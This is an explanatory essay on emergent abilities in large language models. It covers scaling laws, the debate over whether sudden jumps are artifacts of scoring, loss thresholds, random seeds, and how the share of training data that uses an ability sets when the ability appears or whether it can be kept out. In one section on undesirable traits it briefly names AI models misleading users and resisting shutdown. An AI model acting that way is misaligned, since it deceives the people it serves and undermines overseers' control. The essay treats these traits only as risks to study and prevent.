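# Bringing wanted capabilities forward and keeping unwanted ones out as AI models grow

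## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Abilities such as arithmetic, translation and programming develop during training rather than being programmed one by one. Training can also produce abilities that developers don't want, such as breaking into computer systems. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) asked what controls which abilities emerge and when, and how to "make desirable abilities emerge faster, and ensure undesirable abilities never emerge".

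The three Stanford computer scientists asked the question because a larger model might one day acquire a dangerous capability without warning. They did not try to answer it. Their paper addresses the prior question of whether the sudden jumps that other researchers had reported are real or come from the way researchers score models. Their wording also joins two aims of very different strength, since "faster" describes an improvement on current practice and "never" covers every model that anyone will ever train.

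### Training, loss and scale

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on the token that actually follows is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives about 2.3. A model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. During training, an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch of text to lower the loss.

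Pretraining, the long first phase, repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers often add mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data. They usually finish with post-training, which combines instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

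Compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, measured in FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about six operations per parameter per training token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND FLOP.

The same paper set out scaling laws for language models, formulas that predict loss from the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power of each quantity, provided the other two are not in short supply. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent. When developers allocate compute optimally, the exponent for compute is about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about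 11 per cent.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, refined the formula with more than 400 training runs, on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues minimised L for a fixed compute budget, 6ND, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. They tested this on Chinchilla, a model well beyond the sizes used for the fit. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and beat it across a wide range of tasks. Once developers settle how to split a budget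 between parameters and tokens, compute alone is a fair measure of a model's scale. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling laws as local empirical models, since the slope differs from one experimental regime to another.

All of this concerns average error over a large body of text. Performance on a single task can change abruptly even while the average changes smoothly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, or followed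 no clear trend. Results on the same task could also differ between laboratories. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved smoothly while the performance of another group's rose and fell. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement may reduce some of this irregularity.

How loss relates to a model's abilities depends on the pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale and architecture, as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise finds that the choice of pretraining data is the main influence on how training loss relates to loss on other tasks. This matters for Schaeffer and colleagues' question because if loss fixed every ability regardless of the data, developers could only move all abilities forward together or hold all of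 them back. Since the relationship depends on the data, developers have at least some room to choose which abilities to bring forward.

### When an ability appears

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As compute increases, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition, alongside Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to it. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University policy centre, uses a looser sense in which every ability of a neural network is emergent, because people design only the network's structure and its training algorithm. The looser sense is enough for asking how to bring abilities forward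 or keep them out, because an ability that grows gradually still becomes useful or dangerous at some level of compute.

In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the ability to add and subtract three-digit numbers appeared in OpenAI's GPT-3 family at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Ganguli and colleagues report that accuracy on addition was under 1 per cent for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion, and 80 per cent at 175 billion.

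Another example, with a much higher threshold, is Word in Context, a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance when given one worked example, and Chinchilla also failed. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM then passed the test at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute, without the architectural changes they had proposed. Both tasks are harmless, and the models date from 2020 to 2022, so these figures illustrate what a threshold is but don't show where a dangerous ability would appear.

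The scale at which an ability emerges also varies between models. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 2 × 10²² FLOP, but Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and differences in architecture may explain this, though nobody has tested the differences one at a time because it would be too expensive. They conclude that the scale at which an ability emerges is "not an immutable property of the ability", which is why it makes sense to ask how to make abilities emerge sooner.

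### What "undesirable" covers

The word "undesirable" covers at least three things that call for different remedies. The first is hazardous knowledge, such as the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous. The second is hazardous skill, such as the ability to find a flaw in unfamiliar software, exploit it and stay undetected. The third is a bad disposition, such as a tendency to mislead users or to resist being shut down. Knowledge and skill are part of a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do on a kind of task when someone prompts it or lightly trains it to try. A disposition is what the model tends to do.

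Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, base their whole scheme for testing models on the distinction between capability and disposition. They want developers to run one set of tests for dangerous capabilities and another for a model's propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. Deception illustrates why both sets are needed. Their table of nine dangerous capabilities lists it as a skill that includes composing believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect a listener and keeping track of what to withhold. A model could have all of these abilities and never deceive a user. For example, an assistant that helps novelists with their plots would need most of them.

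A model's dispositions can also change while its capabilities stay the same. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that larger models could produce more toxic text, and that a prompt with examples of helpful and honest behaviour reduced it. The prompt did not change the parameters, so the model still had whatever enabled it to write toxic text.

Shevlane and colleagues say a dangerous capability leads to extreme harm through misuse, where a person has the bad intent, or through misalignment, where the harm comes from the model's own dispositions. A model that lacks the capability is safe in both cases, at least for that kind of harm. Good dispositions, including a firm habit of refusing, protect only until someone finds a way around them. This is the reason to work on capabilities even though training a model to refuse is much easier.

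The difference between knowledge and skill is more practical. Hazardous knowledge is often contained in particular documents, which developers can try to find and leave out of the training data. But a model may develop hazardous skills through ordinary practice at coding, planning or chemistry, without any single document being the source.

Many abilities are also dual-use, meaning they serve both good and bad ends. A model that finds security flaws helps both the software's owner and an intruder. Shevlane and colleagues list long-horizon planning as a dangerous capability, but it is much of what a business would want from an automated assistant. They leave out generally useful abilities such as understanding text, though they grant that these could also contribute to harm. So whether an ability is desirable depends on who will use it. A company that serves vetted security firms may want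 to bring forward a skill that a company releasing its model for anyone to download would want to keep out.

Narrowing a product's purpose does not narrow the abilities of the model it uses. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. Removing an ability from the model would have stopped players from using it, but would also have denied it to users with a good reason to want it.

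### Two thresholds

Two quantities are enough to restate the question. C_w is the compute at which a wanted ability appears, and C_u is the compute at which an unwanted one appears. Both depend on the training recipe, meaning the data, architecture and training method. "Appears" means that the model reaches a chosen score when a competent person tries hard to get its best performance.

Speeding up a wanted ability means finding a recipe with a lower C_w, and delaying an unwanted one means finding one with a higher C_u. Preventing the unwanted ability would require a recipe under which no amount of compute produces it, so C_u would have no finite value. A developer with a compute budget C gets the wanted ability without the unwanted one if C_w ≤ C < C_u. This notation suits capabilities better than dispositions, which may not have a compute threshold.

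Lowering C_w is clearly possible. Wei and colleagues recount that instruction tuning at first helped only models of about 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work, human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones after it was post-trained with human feedback.

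Better methods of this kind can also reduce the compute needed for unwanted abilities. A delay therefore shrinks both as budgets rise towards C_u and as better methods lower C_u. If a developer raises C_u a hundredfold and the largest budgets grow fourfold a year, the delay lasts about 3.3 years. If better methods also halve the compute that the ability requires each year, it lasts about 2.2. These growth rates are only illustrative, but Word in Context is a real case of an accidental delay. GPT-3 lacked the ability in 2020 and PaLM had it in 2022, so an eightfold gap in compute delayed it by two years.

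A delay of that length can still be useful because it gives defenders time to prepare, and an actor whose budget stays small may never reach the threshold. For a single model that nobody trains further, raising C_u above the compute used to train it works as well as prevention. But it is no longer equivalent to prevention once someone else can continue the training or build a larger model with the same recipe, because enough compute could still produce the unwanted capability.

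Delay and prevention also need different evidence. A developer can measure a delay by training models with and without the countermeasure at several budgets and comparing where the ability appears. A claim of prevention also covers budgets that nobody has tried. Finding no trace of an ability at any scale up to 10²⁴ FLOP is equally consistent with a C_u of 10²⁵ and an infinite C_u. For example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed on Word in Context, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that such models could never do the task.

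An infinite C_u is still conceivable. Wei and colleagues think some abilities may never emerge, such as those for tasks far outside even a very large training set. To claim this for a dangerous ability, a developer would need a reason why the data and training method cannot produce it, because a flat curve over the tested range is not enough. The developer would also have to name the ability beforehand, since nobody can estimate C_u for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues point out that some of a model's capabilities may remain unknown until a user happens to enter an input that reveals them.

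## When an ability counts as having emerged

The compute thresholds C_w and C_u depend on which test a model must pass and with what score, and Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence specifies neither. Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer, and a model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others. If the pass mark is 10 per cent of answers fully correct, the ability appears when the model gets about 79 per cent of tokens right. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, the ability appears when the model gets about 99 per cent of tokens right, which could take far more compute.

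A claim that one recipe produces an ability sooner than another is meaningful only if the same test and pass mark are used for both. It is even harder to establish that a recipe never produces an ability. A model that gets half its tokens right will produce a fully correct ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 such questions, it will usually score zero, the same as a model that gets every token wrong.

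### From token errors to whole answers

Schaeffer and colleagues built their "mirage" explanation on this gap between tokens and answers. For illustration, they apply the scaling laws to each token of the answer, so that its loss is a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative

By the definition of loss, the probability of the right token is p = exp(−loss), which climbs smoothly towards 1. But many tests give credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, then:

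accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Per-token accuracy rises by less than a fifth from the top row to the bottom, while whole-answer accuracy rises more than fivefold. The usual way of plotting results adds to the effect, because each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the model's size. Whole-answer accuracy equals exp(−L × loss), so halving the loss changes the accuracy to its square root. A model that starts at 0.01 per cent would rise to 1, 10, 32 and then 56 per cent as its loss halved four times. On a graph this looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise, although the loss has halved at every step.

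Scoring the same answers by token edit distance removes the bend. This distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the expected distance is about L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to the per-token error.

Multiple-choice tests distort the curve differently. A model usually gets one point if it gives the right option the highest probability and zero otherwise, so a tiny shift in probability between two close options can turn a zero into a one. The Brier score avoids this by adding up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct ones.

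Schaeffer and colleagues identify two sources of false jumps besides the formula. Small test sets cannot measure low accuracies, and researchers often have few large models to test. When they did their work, OpenAI offered four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

They concede that errors are not really independent. If a model's errors tend to occur in the same answers, more answers will be fully correct than p^L predicts.

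### The tests on arithmetic and BIG-Bench

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models two worked examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Accuracy showed the familiar jump with model size on answers of four or five digits, while token edit distance on the same outputs improved steadily. With more test questions, the researchers found that even the smallest model scored above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

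For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published scores from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. Two all-or-nothing metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92 per cent of the cases in a hand-compiled list of emergent abilities. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score. They also deliberately produced jumps in small image networks. The networks' reconstruction error fell smoothly, but they seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly when the score counted only images below a chosen error.

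In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper makes the weaker claim that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and says that nothing in it rules out real ones. It also says that the best metric depends on what people want from the model. For many hazards, that may well be an all-or-nothing metric, since one wrong step can make a laboratory procedure fail completely. In such a case, the jump in accuracy is weak evidence of what changed inside the model, but users can still suddenly do more with it.

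### Disputes over the curves

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the result fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, go further and dispute how the arithmetic graphs were read. They think several of the edit-distance curves look irregular, and they doubt that the metric measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good objection to using edit distance to measure the ability to add, but a weaker one to using it as an early sign that a model is getting more digits right.

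Berti and colleagues also object to the graph for the larger test sets because its logarithmic vertical axis makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look like one more step. The rise is large, but it falls between the 175-billion-parameter model and the next smaller one, so the data cannot settle how abrupt it is. The formula p^L also predicts a large rise there. Their stronger objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the match between formula and data by eye, without a statistical test.

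Performance on some tasks also jumps under metrics that give partial credit. These tasks include naming chemical elements, transliterating words into the phonetic alphabet and translating French into English. The translation example is weak because its metric, BLEU, counts overlapping runs of words, and Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU drops sharply after a small increase in token errors. The mirage explanation doesn't easily account for the other tasks.

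A survey of many more models suggests gradual change. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But such a leaderboard pools models trained on different data, so if each model family had a sharp threshold at a different size, the pooled curve could still look gradual.

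### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted task performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested snapshots about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same corpus, tokeniser and architecture.

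On each of 12 harmless benchmarks, models with equal loss performed about equally well, regardless of size. Performance on eight of them improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exam questions), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. The 28 smaller models never performed better than chance on any of the four.

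Du and colleagues then repeated the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the right option stayed flat until loss fell to the same threshold of 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but only because models became less confident, without getting any better at picking the answer. This early improvement therefore doesn't support Schaeffer and colleagues. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, and a model that is confidently wrong scores worse, so a model can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident.

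A metric can improve smoothly because it measures something other than the ability. But Du and colleagues did not apply the continuous metrics to the mathematics problems, so the choice of metric might still explain the apparent emergence there.

They propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the loss at which the ability appears, the older definition follows as a special case. With the number of training tokens fixed, loss falls with size as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor that no model size can get below, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The ability then appears at

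N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The loss value of 2.2 is meaningful only within this experiment, because an equally capable model would have a different loss with another corpus or tokeniser. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues warn that there may be no further tipping points at larger scales.

### The part played by chance

Researchers usually train one model at each size, with one random seed, the number that fixes random choices in training such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks on two toy tasks with hundreds of seeds at each size. In one task, the networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with position hints, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Each size had 200 runs that differed only in the seed.

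At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had largely learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size would see a sudden jump if one run came from the failing cluster and the run at the next size came from the successful one, though a different seed could give a smooth curve on the same task.

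The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

The change from no successful runs to some really was abrupt. It came at a minimum capacity of three layers or, in a separate series of networks, a width of two attention heads. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so an estimate of the threshold from one run per size would probably have been too high.

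Training a language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 500-million-parameter version with 80 different seeds, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at chance or better, and above 20 per cent all of them scored at roughly chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably reached that level at 10 per cent.

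The ability in question was modest. Runs that scored near zero failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the clusters mostly separate models that had relearned the format from those that had not.

These results complicate the loss account. The distribution of training losses across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, even though their MMLU results were clustered. Near a threshold, a normal-looking training loss may not show whether a particular run has acquired the ability.

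An experiment on English grammar bears more directly on steering. Small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and an incorrect one, which moves the first auxiliary. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. Raising the share that favoured the correct rule made networks more likely to learn it, but with some random seeds they still learned the wrong rule even when all of those sentences favoured the correct one.

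### Opposite trends that cancel out

An average score can also stay flat while scores on different groups of questions move in opposite directions. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) compares 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, and groups the questions by difficulty. It uses a variant of the Brier score that considers only the right option's share of the total probability given to all the options.

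As models grew, performance on the hard questions got worse before it got better, while performance on the easy ones improved, declined, then improved again. At first the two trends roughly cancelled out, so overall performance stagnated. It began to rise sharply at about the scale where performance on the easy questions started improving again. On MMLU and arithmetic, the sharp rise was visible even under the continuous metric, but on a set of Persian questions it was not.

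One of the hard questions asks in which direction heat does not flow. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave the correct option, from cold to hot without external energy, an average probability of 18 per cent, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29 per cent to the option that would be right without the "not". A slightly better model may do worse on such a question because it has learned to answer a simpler, similar question.

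Part of the pattern may still come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo graded difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, then plotted the trend for those same models. If the smallest models guess, a question that mid-sized models happened to get confidently wrong would fall in a hard group and show a dip.

Zhao and colleagues found a U shape with a different cause. As they widened networks trained to count, average accuracy fell and then rose because the share of runs that succeeded did the same. The successful runs kept improving throughout.

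Wu and Lo used their result for forecasting. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, then averaged the curves and converted the average into accuracy. This method predicted the rise on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they identified the threshold from the full data and chose the form of the curves after seeing the U shapes, which a developer forecasting a new ability could not do.

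### What to track, and how many times to train

If an ability rests on a smooth underlying quantity, developers can steer it long before anyone could use it. They can train small models with two recipes and compare the probabilities the models assign to the correct tokens, even while both models get nearly every whole answer wrong. A low score is also poor evidence of safety. On the ten-token task, halving the loss twice raises a model's accuracy from 1 per cent to 32 per cent. Du and colleagues' results suggest also checking that the chosen quantity separates right answers from wrong ones, and Wu and Lo's suggest tracking easy and hard questions separately.

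If an ability depends on a loss threshold, limiting model size will not keep it out, because a smaller model can reach the same loss with more training tokens. Developers also cannot separate two abilities that share a threshold by stopping training early. In Du and colleagues' experiment, performance on exam questions and mathematics problems began to rise sharply at the same loss, about 2.2, so if one ability had been wanted and the other unwanted, C_w and C_u would have been equal. Changing the training data can break the link between loss and ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models with matching loss differed greatly in their emergent abilities after a shift in the data.

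Under the loss account, an ability will never emerge from training on a given dataset, at any scale, if its loss threshold lies below E, the loss of an ideal predictor on that data. Unfortunately, nobody knows the threshold of an ability that hasn't emerged.

When chance affects whether an ability emerges, one run without the ability is weak evidence that the training recipe prevents it. If a recipe produces a dangerous ability in 30 per cent of runs, a single run will miss it 70 per cent of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent, a developer would need 59 runs, all without the ability. A company that wants to release one finished model can test that model directly, but anyone who claims that a recipe prevents an ability needs repeated runs. These are practical only with small models,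 which may lack the ability only because they are too small to develop it.

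## How training data determines which abilities form and when

Small models take little compute to train, so researchers can train dozens of them, changing one feature of the training data at a time to see how it affects an ability. Most of what they know about the influence of data comes from experiments like these on harmless tasks, such as recalling invented biographies. The most important factor seems to be how much of the data involves using the ability, and an ability tends to form sooner when more of it does. The arrangement and variety of the data also matter, and some facts may be too rare for a model of a given size to learn at all.

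### How often an ability is useful

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea about frequency into a theory. They suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. One example is the skill of continuing a numbered sequence. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and training produces the most useful quanta first. If k = 1 is the most useful quantum, k = 2 the next and so on, the theory assumes that quantum k helps with this share of all predictions:

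p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps, the loss of a model with the first n quanta exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to n^−α. The average loss then follows a smooth scaling law even though models learn each quantum abruptly.

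The theory also predicts when a model learns each quantum. Michaud and colleagues assume that this happens once the training data contains a threshold number, τ, of examples that use the quantum. If a fraction p_k of examples use it, a dataset of D examples contains about D × p_k such examples, so the model learns the quantum when D reaches about τ/p_k.

Some arithmetic under this simple assumption shows what it would mean for developers. Suppose an ability needs a million relevant tokens:

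| Relevant share of the data | Tokens before the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (ten times as much relevant data) | 10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 (the starting point) | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (99 per cent of it removed) | 10 trillion |

Developers could therefore change the amount of relevant data to bring a wanted ability forward or delay an unwanted one. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so removing 99 per cent of the relevant data multiplies C_u by 100. If developers also enlarge the model in step with the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, training on a hundred times the tokens takes 10,000 times the compute. The true factor is probably smaller, because the theory does not account for larger models learning more from each token. Researchers have since measured such slowdowns directly in filtering experiments.

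Under this assumption, C_u is infinite only if the relevant share is exactly zero, which is hard to achieve because text on harmless subjects may require the same skill.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to fit it. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

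The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions draw on several quanta, but it would also fit a smooth process without any quanta.

They also tried to measure how common the quanta are by sorting 10,000 tokens into clusters that seemed to depend on the same skill in the smallest model. Cluster sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08. The measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

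Michaud and colleagues consider the discreteness of abilities their riskiest assumption. The frequency arithmetic doesn't require it, because even a gradual ability would improve on the same schedule if progress depended only on the number of relevant tokens seen. They also suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. The frequency would be easier to estimate for a specific fact than for a skill such as planning, which could help in many kinds of text.

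### Proportions too small to learn from

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that longer training sometimes cannot make up for a small share of relevant data, although the arithmetic implies that it always can. They invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed their biographies into educational web pages. They then trained Pythia models on the mixture and asked them to complete sentences such as one giving a person's birthplace. They counted an answer only if it was exactly right.

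Gu and colleagues found that a 70-million-parameter model, trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people, recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up a quarter of the mixture or less. Above 30 per cent, recall rose steadily. For a 410-million-parameter model given biographies of 1.28 million people, recall was near zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mixture and reached 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. When the smaller model was trained on 512 billion tokens with biographies at 20 per cent, it saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

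Similar thresholds appeared in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They also showed up in the loss on the biographies, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever lowers the total loss most. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency in the mixture, f. The alternative is to spend that bit on web text, where returns diminish. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^−α, the gain from one more unit is proportional to M^−(α+1). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold:

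f_threshold ∝ M^−(α+1)

Below the threshold, longer training doesn't help because using the model's capacity for other things lowers its loss more. The quantization model leads to the same formula when capacity is the bottleneck. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, a model can fit only a limited number of them, so it learns the most common ones and none of the rarer ones. The frequency arithmetic therefore applies only to abilities that fit within the model's capacity.

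To test the formula, Gu and colleagues made some biographies much more common than others and found the rarest group that models of each size could recall. That group's frequency fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15, reasonably close to the 1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

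A filter for unwanted knowledge can therefore work on one model and fail on a larger one trained on the same data. A developer who tests the filter on small models would see almost no recall with or without filtering, and so would learn nothing about how the large model will behave.

The share of documents a filter removes is also a poor guide to its effect. Removing 90 per cent of documents at random makes every fact about ten times rarer, which may push all of them below the threshold. Removing every document about nine out of ten facts can remove a similar share, but it leaves the remaining facts as common as before.

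The effect also occurs with skills, at least very simple ones. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. Small models showed the same sudden change from failure to success as the share of mathematics or the size of the model increased. The researchers leave more complex reasoning to future work.

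Gu and colleagues found some evidence in ordinary language models too. They tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on about 14,000 factual questions, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact appears in web text. Larger models in each family could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, though the slope differed between families. This supports the formula less directly than the biographies do, because page views are only a stand-in for frequency and nobody varied the training data.

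The theory also suggests two ways to teach a model more from a small share of its training data. One is to discard part of that share and show the rest more often. When Gu and colleagues kept half of the 1.28 million invented biographies, the 410-million-parameter model's recall rose from near zero to 37 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent, each biography still appeared too rarely, and recall was again near zero.

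The other method is to add compact versions of the same facts. The researchers continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mix of general text and real Wikipedia biographies, with the biographies making up 10 per cent. They then added short records of each person's name, birth date and occupation, totalling 30 per cent of the length of the original biographies, while keeping the combined share of biographies and records at 10 per cent. The model learned 20 times as many facts. A filter that removes long articles but misses a compact table of the same facts could therefore leave much of the knowledge in the training data.

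### Repetition and the formation of attention patterns

Even when a model has enough capacity, the arrangement of a fixed number of relevant examples can affect how early an ability forms. This is partly because of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. At the start of training, attention is spread about evenly over the text, and the model has to learn to concentrate it on the few tokens that matter.

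Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The emergence of sparse attention*, using a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A network receives T random vectors of d numbers each, and the correct answer depends only on the last vector. The network has to learn which vector to use and what calculation to perform on it. While attention is spread evenly, the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the input, so the network learns the calculation slowly. Until it has learned some of the calculation, concentrating attention brings almost no benefit. The error therefore barely changes for a long time, then falls quickly once progress on each part starts to speed up the other.

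In simulations, the length of this plateau was roughly proportional to T√d/B, where B is the number of times the relevant vector appears in the sequence. Showing the vector four times instead of once therefore cuts the plateau to about a quarter of its length. Small two-layer transformers behaved similarly, although the exponents changed with the architecture and the optimiser.

Zucchet and colleagues then tested a task closer to language, in which a transformer reads a list of paired tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and has to supply its partner. Doubling the number of pairs made the ability take nearly five times as long to appear. Repeating the relevant token within a list made the ability appear up to four times as fast, and asking about two particular tokens more often across the whole training set made it appear about twice as fast. These gains held on test lists without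 repetition. But with too much repetition, the transformers learned shortcuts that failed on the test, such as choosing the most frequent partner.

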